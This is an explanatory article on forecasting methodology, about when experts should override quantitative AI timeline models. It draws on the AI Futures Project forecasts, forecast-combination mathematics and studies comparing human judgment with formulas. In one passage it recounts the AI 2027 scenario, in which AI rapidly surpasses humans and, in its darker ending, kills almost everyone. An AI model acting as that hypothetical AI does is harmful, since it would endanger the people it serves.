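# When Expert Judgment Should Override Quantitative Models in AI Timeline Forecasts

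## What an AI timeline model produces and what it means to override it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a company that builds AI or matching the best human experts at nearly every mental task. Forecasters make these forecasts by surveying researchers, reading prediction market odds, using argument and intuition, and building timeline models. A timeline model is a quantitative model that outputs a probability distribution over the date an AI milestone arrives.

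The people who build the best-known of these models move the dates the models produce because they think the models have left something out. An override, or judgmental adjustment, is a change a person makes to a model's forecast for reasons the model does not include. For example, an economist overrides a model when she lowers its growth projection because she has heard that a strike is coming. The all-things-considered forecast is the distribution a forecaster ends up with after any override.

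The best-documented case in AI forecasting began on April 3, 2025, with the publication of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In its detailed scenario, AI systems take over the programming at a leading AI company early in 2027, speed up the research that improves them, and far surpass human experts within about a year. The scenario has two endings, and in the darker one AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions, built much of the accompanying timeline model. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its model and forecasts several times. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

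Three questions follow for anyone who writes or reads such forecasts. When does an override improve on the model's output, and when does it make the forecast worse? If the distribution behind a scenario spans decades, which year should forecasters choose as the headline date, the year readers associate with the scenario, and how should they show the spread? How can forecasters guard against motivated adjustment, in which their wishes rather than the evidence determine an override's direction or size?

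### From a trend to a distribution of dates

A timeline model needs a milestone, a measurable quantity that moves toward it, and a guess about how far that quantity still has to go. The simplest example from the AI Futures Project has three inputs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it to forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They tracked coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at such companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtracted 1 and assumed that the result doubles at a steady pace.

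Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and the model's date is May 2028. In general, with *u* for today's uplift, *U* for the uplift at the milestone and *D* for the doubling time:

months to arrival = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

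All three inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo's evidence for today's uplift ranged from an experiment by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, which found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, to a survey inside the AI company Anthropic, whose staff reported about 4. Changing the uplift from 2 to 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and changing it to 1.2 pushes the date back to May 2029.

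A modeler gives each uncertain input a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the resulting date, and repeats the process thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. If 230 of every 1,000 runs reach the milestone before the end of 2027, the model's chance of arrival by then is 23%.

The ranges can be enormous. The April 2025 model behind *AI 2027* extended a trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes with a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, had to guess what time horizon an AI would need before it could replace the best programmers. Lifland's central value was ten years, and he gave an 80% probability that the true value lay between one month and 1,200 years. The top of his range is so high because he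 doubted that METR's test tasks represent real work well, and thought an AI might need an absurdly long horizon on the tests to have one of a few months on the job (AI Futures Project, *Beyond The Last Horizon*). Most of the ranges in the *AI 2027* model are also lognormal, so they stretch much further above the middle value than below it, and runs that draw several high values at once produce very late dates.

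### One distribution, several truthful dates

The table below shows the kind of distribution that comes out. The numbers are invented, for a model run at the start of 2026.

| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| 2028 | 12% | 35% |
| 2029 | 9% | 44% |
| 2030 | 7% | 51% |
| 2031 | 6% | 57% |
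| 2032 | 5% | 62% |
| 2033 | 4% | 66% |
| 2034 | 3% | 69% |
| 2035 | 3% | 72% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 82% |
| 2041–2050 | 8% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The row for 2036–2040 holds more probability than the row for 2030 only because it covers five years. The model median is the date by which the model gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Here it is the end of 2030, when the right-hand column passes 50%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates for 10% and 90% chances, and they fall in 2027 and at the end of 2050.

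A writer could therefore accurately report that the most likely year is 2027, that there is a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030, or that there is a 10% chance of not reaching it until after 2050. The headline "2027" would still have an 85% chance of being wrong about the year. A reader who sees the mode in one article and the median in the next will find an apparent three-year delay, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

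The gap between mode and median comes from the long late tail, which exists because a milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive in the past but can take centuries. When Müller and Bostrom asked groups of experts for the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of existing, one group's median answer was 2048 and its mean was 2092. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) explains that outliers are possible toward "later" but not toward "earlier". If the last 10% in the table all fell in 2075, the mean would be about 2036. If it all fell in 2125, the mean would be about 2041, and if any of it counted as "never", there would be no mean. The median is 2030 in all three cases, which is a good reason for forecasters to prefer it.

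Another date that is often published comes from a median-parameter run, in which every input is set to its median. This date is quick to compute and comes with a tidy storyline, but it can differ from the model median. Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The median-parameter run gives 2030, but the chance that both have arrived by then is only one in four, so the model median is later. If either breakthrough were enough, the model median would be earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complained that the Guardian and other newspapers had compared the group's old mode with a median-parameter date from its new model.

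### A date for what?

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer asked why the scenario put superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland first asked what the interviewer meant by that, since "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about". Four milestones recur in the AI Futures Project's work.

The April 2025 model forecast the arrival of the Superhuman Coder (SC), an AI that does an AI company's coding far faster and cheaper than its best engineers. By definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The Automated Coder in the later models has a lower bar, because it only has to be worth more to the company than its human coders.

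The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which AI can replace all human researchers at an AI company, which means choosing experiments as well as writing code. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes TED-AI as a system that could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group's April 2025 definition of SAR also required the AI to be 30 times faster and more numerous than the best researchers, but the group dropped that condition in December.

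Dates for different milestones cannot be compared directly, because forecasters also have to estimate the time between milestones. Someone who expects AC in 2029 and someone who expects TED-AI in 2031 may agree about everything. In April 2025 Lifland added a year to his SC date to get one for TED-AI, while a forecaster who expects AI research to run short of computing power would add far more. The differences are much larger outside this group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor. Some of that gap is real, since an economy may be slow to use what machines can do, but the report also notes that wording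 alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions. The April 2025 model left out wars, pandemics, government slowdowns and serious supply disruptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not settled whether they were allowing for deliberate slowdowns. For a reader who expects strict regulation, all of these dates are too early.

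### Where judgment enters

Judgment can change a forecast through the choice of model, the choice of its inputs, or a change to its output. *Operational Research* (2023), a broad review of that field, makes a similar division between selecting models, setting their parameters, and adjusting a statistical forecast. Only a change to the output is openly an override, but a forecaster can get the same effect by changing the model or its inputs.

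The choice of model in the April 2025 forecast included the shape of the curve for how AI time horizons grow. METR had measured a time horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, for an Anthropic model of early 2025. Nikola Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about a month and a half of working time, or 250 hours, which is a thousand times longer, or about ten doublings. At the forecast's central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 45 months. The forecast also allowed for the possibility that doublings get easier, because a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the wait falls to 29 months. With Lifland's requirement of ten years of working time, the two curves give 73 and 37 months. The shrinking intervals add up to no more than 45 months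 however many doublings there are, so the horizon required has little effect on the forecast under that curve.

These sums leave out other parts of the model, such as AI speeding up AI research, but the choice of curve matters as much in the full versions. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that switching to an ordinary exponential, with his other inputs unchanged, made his AC date five years later. The data did not settle which curve was right, because METR's doubling time was 7 months over 2019–2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 on, which fits either an accelerating trend or a temporary burst. Lifland gave the two curves 45% each and put the remaining 10% on a slowdown. That split is reasonable, but it is a judgment that affects the forecast by years.

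Judgment applied through a model's inputs is harder to see than a change to its output. In the three-input uplift model, the Anthropic staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift grows more slowly. The formula gives May 2028 with 5 months and November 2027 with 3.5. If he had entered 3.5 and added six months to the result, he would have reached the same date with an override that everyone could see. Seeing a model's results can also influence a forecaster's choice of inputs. The three authors tried to avoid this by not looking at results while they chose their numbers, though a footnote to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* discloses that Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

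The clearest way to override a model is to change its output. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates to the April 2025 model, gave the usual reason for doing so, which is that it is hard to consider every factor inside a fixed framework. A forecaster may suspect bugs, or expect a shortage of training data that the model has no term for, as Lifland did in December 2025 when he moved his AC median to a later date. Or there may be a broken-leg case, a rare, decisive fact that the model does not account for, such as a new law that halts the training of larger systems.

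Economists who study these adjustments define judgment as the difference between the published forecast and a mechanical baseline. They have trouble measuring it because, as *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) notes, outsiders can rarely see the baseline. Measuring it is easier for AI timelines because the AI Futures Project publishes its model's output alongside each forecaster's all-things-considered dates. The difference between the two still understates the judgment involved, since the group says that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. But because both dates are on record, critics can check which was closer once the milestone arrives.

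## When an override should help, in theory

### The broken-leg case

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In his example, a formula based on a man's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows him then reports that he has just broken his leg. The sensible forecast drops to almost zero, however well the formula has done on other nights.

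This override works because the formula has no input for a broken leg, the effect is large, its direction is clear, and such events are rare. An override of a timeline model can fail on any of these four conditions.

A cause that a model never names is not necessarily outside the model, because the trend may already reflect it. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies and argued that past data already capture most past changes, so expert knowledge helps mainly with recent or pending ones. One of their examples is a company's decision to stop marketing a product, which past sales figures cannot reflect. A forecaster who predicts a later date for an AI milestone because chips are sometimes scarce is probably adjusting for something the trend already includes, since chips were scarce in some of the years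 it covers. The trend would not already include the effects of a blockade of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

The effect has to be large because the forecaster's estimate of it will be partly wrong. Suppose a fact delays a milestone by *d* years, and the forecaster's estimates of such delays are typically off by *s* years. Ignoring the fact adds *d*² to the expected squared error of the forecast, and adjusting for it adds *s*², so the override helps only if *d* is larger than *s*. For example, adjusting for a one-year delay that the forecaster can only estimate to within two years makes the forecast worse on average.

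A broken leg can only keep the man at home, but many facts about AI could move a date earlier or later. If a government took over the leading AI company, its money might speed up the work and its secrecy rules might slow it down. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to a two-year delay and a 40% chance to a two-year speedup should expect a net delay of 0.4 years, or about five months.

Rarity matters because forecasters also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose one forecast in 50 involves a real broken leg, and a careful forecaster notices 90% of these but also thinks she sees one in 10% of ordinary cases. Over 1,000 forecasts, she overrides the model 18 times for a real broken leg and 98 times for an imagined one. If one forecast in five involved a real broken leg, most of her overrides would be right, but the modeler should then add an input for events that common.

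*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how easily a special case can turn out to be ordinary. Dawes told his colleagues on a graduate admissions committee at Oregon that they would see only applicants above a cutoff on grades and test scores. He then secretly passed on any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have a strength that the numbers missed. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cutoff with a particular strength, another above it had a comparable one. Similarly, an impressive new AI system is a reason to expect a milestone earlier than the trend implies only if it is more impressive than the systems that produced the trend.

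### Combining a model with an expert

Most of what experts know is less decisive than a broken leg. An expert may just think the model's date is too early, and the forecaster then has to decide how far to move it. Bates and Granger solved this problem in 1969 for two forecasts of the same quantity, and *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) examines when their solution becomes unreliable.

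Let *m* be the error spread of the model, meaning the standard deviation of its errors, and let *e* be the error spread of the expert. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. If neither forecast is too early or too late on average, the weight on the model that makes the combined error smallest is

weight on the model = (*e*² − *r·m·e*) / (*m*² + *e*² − 2*r·m·e*)

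The expert gets the rest of the weight, and the squared error of the combination is

combined error² = *m*²*e*²(1 − *r*²) / (*m*² + *e*² − 2*r·m·e*)

Suppose the model's error spread is 3 years and the expert's is 4. If their errors are uncorrelated, the weight on the model is 16/25, or 0.64, and the combined error is 2.4 years, a fifth less than the model's alone, even though the expert is less accurate. If the correlation is 0.5, the weight rises to 10/13, or 0.77, and the combined error is about 2.9 years, hardly better than the model alone. The last column of the table shows how far to move the model's date if the expert's date is four years later.

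| Correlation of errors | Weight on the model | Error of best combination | Error with equal weights | Change to the model's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.4 years | 2.5 years | 17 months later |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.9 years | 3.0 years | 11 months later |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.0 years | 3.3 years | none |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | 25 months earlier |

The expert's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the two error spreads, here 3/4. Above that, the weight is negative, and the forecaster should move from the model's date in the direction away from the expert's. When two forecasts err in the same direction and the expert's usually errs further, the truth is more likely to be on the opposite side of the model's date from the expert's. Radchenko and colleagues warn that the weights are very unstable in this region, because a small mistake about the correlation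 changes them a great deal. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which here means using the model's date.

An expert who built the model is likely to be in the lower half of the table. She has seen the same data, chosen the inputs and settled on the shape of the curve, so the model probably shares her errors about AI progress. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, conclude from some fifty years of research that combining forecasts is unlikely to improve accuracy when the forecasts draw on highly overlapping information. Dawes and colleagues distinguish four cases, in which the expert's information and the model's are identical, one contains the other, they partly overlap, or they have nothing in common. If they are identical, the expert can improve on the model only by using the same facts better, and studies that compare experts with formulas suggest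 that is unlikely.

A model's builder knows what she left out of it, which the output does not show. Her knowledge that the model has no term for a shortage of training data, for example, deserves more weight than her general feeling that the date is too early, because her errors about a shortage are separate from the model's errors. The general feeling deserves little weight because the beliefs behind it also produced the date.

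The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the error spreads and the correlation. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that when she has to estimate the weight, her uncertainty about it adds to the combined error. In the simplest case, where errors in the weight are independent of the forecasts, the squared error grows by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, that difference has a variance of 13. If her weight is typically off by 0.23, the extra error cancels the whole gain over using the model alone.

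AI forecasters have little basis for estimating these weights, because each milestone arrives only once and nobody has a record of past errors in dating it. Armstrong and Collopy recommend equal weights as the benchmark, and any other weights should come from earlier research, not from the opinions of the experts involved. Equal weights do almost as well as the best weights in the top row of the table. In the second row they already do slightly worse than the model alone, so they give too much weight to an expert who built the model.

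### Doubt about the model itself

The combination formula treats two dates as noisy readings of the same quantity. But a forecaster often has a more basic worry about a timeline model, such as that time horizons on test tasks have little to do with replacing engineers. If she is right, the model's date is uninformative and she should ignore it. She does not know whether she is right, so she has to average over the two possibilities.

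*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the formula for this, applied to scientific estimates of catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. It argues that a report's figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

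For the chance that a milestone arrives by a given date, the same formula is

P = *w* × P(model) + (1 − *w*) × P(alternative)

Here *w* is the probability that the model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. P(alternative) is the probability the forecaster would give if she learned that the model was inadequate.

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2032, while the alternative gives 10% and 30%. With *w* at 0.6, the combined chance by the end of 2028 is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%, and the combined chance by the end of 2032 is 60%. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it passes 50% in mid-2031. The model's median was the end of 2028, so this much doubt justifies an override that moves the median about two and a half years later.

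| Weight on the model (*w*) | Chance by end of 2028 | Chance by end of 2032 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 80% | End of 2028 |
| 0.8 | 42% | 70% | Early 2030 |
| 0.6 | 34% | 60% | Mid-2031 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 50% | End of 2032 |

The table can also be read in reverse, from a chosen median to the probability it implies. Someone who accepts this alternative and moves the median to the end of 2032 is giving the model only a 40% chance of being adequate. If she would not defend that number, her override is too large. If the alternative's median is the end of 2045, the weighted average of the two medians falls in 2035, four years later than the median of the mixture. That average matches neither view, because someone who is unsure which of two models is right does not expect the milestone to arrive midway between their dates.

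Ord and colleagues estimate *w* by multiplying the chance that the underlying theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are correct. For a timeline model, the theory might be that a measured trend leads to the milestone, and the model might be the particular curve and inputs. A forecaster who puts these chances at 80%, 80% and 95% gets a *w* of 0.61. The chance that the calculations are correct should not be set close to 100%. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real-world use.

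These numbers are guesses, and the alternative is usually harder to estimate than *w*. Stating them still helps, because a 40% chance that the trend is irrelevant is easier to dispute than a forecaster's feeling that 2028 is too soon.

### Why doubt alone does not move the median

Ord and colleagues conceded a general objection to their method, that extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. The objection fails near the extremes, because almost any alternative to a risk of one in a billion is higher and almost any alternative to a probability close to 100% is lower. A timeline model gives 50% at its median date, midway between the extremes, so knowing that the model may contain errors gives no reason to raise or lower that figure.

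Unknown errors do justify a wider distribution. Suppose the model gives 30% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2032. A flatter alternative with the same median gives 40%, 50% and 60%. With *w* at 0.6, the mixture gives 34%, 50% and 72%. Dates before 2028 and after 2032 both become more likely, and the median stays at the end of 2028.

A forecaster needs a reason to expect an earlier or later date before moving the median. A shortage of training data that the model omits suggests a later date, and a new training method that it omits suggests an earlier one. The common observation that projects take longer than planned can also justify a later date, if past forecasts of this kind have tended to be too early.

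A forecaster who distrusts a model with a 2028 median can reasonably fall back on what researchers in general expect, which may be much later. For example, the survey that RAND cites has a median of 2047, though for a harder milestone than automated coding. But the survey then determines the direction of the adjustment, not the doubt about the model. If the model's median were 2060, the same doubt and the same survey would bring the date forward.

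### How a surprise changes the weight

The weight on the model should change as evidence comes in, and forecasters can calculate the change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

new odds on the model = old odds × P(observation if the model is adequate) / P(observation if the alternative is right)

A *w* of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of the model. Suppose AI's measured speedup of coding work stalls for a year, which had a probability of 20% under the model and 60% under the alternative. The odds fall to 0.5 to 1, and *w* falls to one third. If the speedup instead reaches a level that had a probability of 60% under the model and 20% under the alternative, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1 and *w* rises to 0.82. The forecaster must also update the dates that the model and the alternative each give, because the observation is evidence about those dates too.

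Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A new AI system can astonish the public and leave *w* unchanged if the forecaster expected a system about that good under both the model and the alternative. It helps to write the two probabilities down in advance, because after the event it is easy to believe that one's favored view had predicted it.

The passing of a model's median date is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. In the earlier example, the model gave a 50% chance that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2028, and the alternative gave 90%. If 2028 ends without it, the model's weight, *w*, falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and the chance of arrival in the next four years is 39%. The original mixture already implied that figure, because it put 26 of its remaining 66 percentage points in those years. A forecaster who wrote down the mixture beforehand has no reason to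 override the model further when the date passes.

Where forecasts can be checked often, statisticians automate this process. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is its estimated probability given the data, which reflects its forecasting record relative to the other models (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). AI forecasters can do this only for quantities they can already measure. New time-horizon results from METR can help decide between two curves by showing whether the trend is accelerating, but they cannot show how long a time horizon an AI needs to replace an engineer. On that question, *w* remains mostly a matter of judgment until the milestone is close.

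### Double counting

A forecaster double counts when she uses the same evidence once to set a model's inputs and again to justify changing its output. In the last example, the stalled speedup should cut *w* from 0.6 to 0.33. If she multiplies the odds by the same ratio a second time, *w* falls to 0.14, and a single observation has made her 86% sure that the model is wrong.

Double counting is easy to miss when a forecaster's doubt has already shaped one of the model's inputs. Lifland's doubts about METR's tasks had already stretched his range for the required time horizon, which made the April 2025 model's dates later. Moving the output later on the same grounds would have counted those doubts twice. Deferring to other people can cause the same problem. Kokotajlo's doubling time for coding uplift already reflects the views of Lifland and Greenblatt, so averaging the resulting date with theirs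 would give their views extra weight.

Armstrong and Collopy list double counting among the biases of experts. They advise forecasters to fix the weights before seeing the model's forecast, which keeps judgment and model as independent as possible, and to record the weights so that others can check them. With a timeline model, a forecaster can also test for double counting directly. She sets the relevant input to the value she would have chosen if she had never heard of the consideration behind her override, then runs the model again. If the date barely moves, the model had left the consideration out, and an override may be justified. If the date moves by a year, the published date already includes a one-year adjustment, and she should add only any further adjustment she thinks is needed.

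## Head-to-head comparisons of human judgment and formulas

Nobody has a record of how well AI forecasters predict when milestones will happen, but researchers have compared experts with formulas on other predictions since the 1920s. Researchers later studied people who could see a formula's output and overrule it, as forecasters can with a timeline model.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He predicted whether each man would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 facts, such as his age and his crime, were favorable, and prison psychiatrists made predictions from the same records. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe this as the earliest such comparison they know of. The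 table also includes two studies from the 1940s, one predicting the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota and the other predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy.

| Prediction | Formula | Formula's result | Experts' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on parole | Count of 21 facts | 76% of predicted successes and 69% of predicted failures correct | 80–85% and 30–51% |
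| College grades | High school rank and an aptitude test | Correlation with grades of 0.45 for men, 0.70 for women | 0.35 and 0.69 |
| Response to electroshock | 30 ratings, weighted by judgment | 46–90% correct, depending on the outcome | 34–52% |

The college counselors had more information than the formula used, including personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The psychiatrists in the parole study could decline to make predictions in doubtful cases, while Burgess's count covered every man.

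Meehl's 1954 book reviewed 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were chosen, and in all but one the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. The extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that Meehl was cautious about the result. Little was known about the skill of many of the experts, and researchers had tested some formulas on the same people they had used to build them, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Only five studies scored the experts individually, so Meehl could not tell whether a few experts were consistently better than the formula.

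In 1989, when there were nearly 100 studies, Dawes, Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, an article in *Science*. They considered a comparison fair only if the expert and the formula used the same data and the formula was tested on cases not used to build it. They reached the same conclusion Meehl had reached earlier.

The largest count comes from a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 136 studies of health and human behavior. Grove and Meehl gave its first results in 1996. They counted a study as a win only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. Depending on the analysis,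 formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%.

Experts therefore tied with the formula about as often as they lost to it. But in most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and some that it didn't, and the formula never had more information than they did. The eight studies in which experts beat the formula had no field or profession in common, and experts' training and experience made little difference to how well they did against formulas.

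One study that Meehl described suggests that extra information helped so little because people could judge separate facts but could not combine them consistently. Skilled readers of case files rated particular features of clients' first interviews, and a crude index of those ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the progress of 47 new clients. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

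### When people can overrule the formula

Melton compared 14 counselors with a two-variable formula in predicting the grades of 543 freshmen. Eleven counselors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were not significantly better. Counselors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the formula, though this result was borderline significant. Seeing the formula's prediction helped the weaker counselors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

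Dawes, Faust and Meehl described a similar result from a study of progressive brain dysfunction. A formula identified 83% of new cases correctly, against 58% for experienced clinicians working from the same test results. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answer, they reached 75%, still below the formula alone.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants before trial while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and prior arrests and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

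These overrides are hard to score because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody observes whether detention was a mistake. Angelova and colleagues relied on the more or less random assignment of cases to the judges on duty. Judges who release nearly everyone below a given risk score reveal how often such defendants misbehave when free. The researchers extended the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for everyone below that score. They could then work out what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Without matching the release rates, a difference in leniency could look like a difference in skill.

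Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so it could be far off, but other evidence also suggests that many judges detained the wrong people. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

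The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, which raises Meehl's question of whether good judges are consistently good or just lucky. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second, which means much of the difference lasted.

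The better judges were no more experienced than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants. The only background trait that predicted performance was police work. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The better judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

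*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied overrides at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call center work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks went to paid training. The test was informative. An earlier version of the paper estimated that introducing it lengthened stays by about 15%, and among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds.

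After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not measure, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires. Instead, their hires left sooner, even when the applicants had similar scores. The managers did not appear to be accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, since exceptions were not linked to higher output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

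The hiring evidence is weaker than the court evidence, because nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues ran checks to limit these problems but could not remove them. Frequent overriding was associated with worse results among the hiring managers but did not predict performance among the judges. The fact that a forecaster rarely overrides a model therefore does not show that her overrides are good.

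### Why people override

People often reject a formula because they have seen it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments in which participants saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both, or neither. One task was to predict how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

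A timeline model is vulnerable to this reaction because its errors are easier to see than those of a forecaster with vaguer expectations. Its median date passes, or a benchmark score it predicted turns out wrong. A forecaster who abandons the model for her own view as soon as its median date passes may be repeating the participants' mistake.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers reduced the aversion by letting people adjust a model's estimates. Participants estimated students' percentile scores on a standardized math test and could base their pay on their own estimates or on a model's, knowing that the model missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged, and about three quarters chose it when they could move each one by up to ten points. In a second experiment, nearly as many people chose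 the model with a limit of two points as with a limit of ten, so participants wanted some control but not necessarily much. Those who could make changes were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model.

Capping the size of overrides would limit the damage from a bad one, but it would also block the large changes that a broken-leg case requires. A two-point limit on changes to each student's forecast does little harm when each student matters little to the total. A six-month limit on changes to the forecast for a single milestone would rule out a sensible response to a law that halted training for three years.

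People also overrate forecasts they have already made. Armstrong and Collopy describe a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants forecast a time series, saw a statistical forecast, and then revised their own. They gave their first forecast too much weight, even after learning how inaccurate it was and how reliable the statistical one was. Someone forecasting AI timelines who held a view before running a model is likely to do the same.

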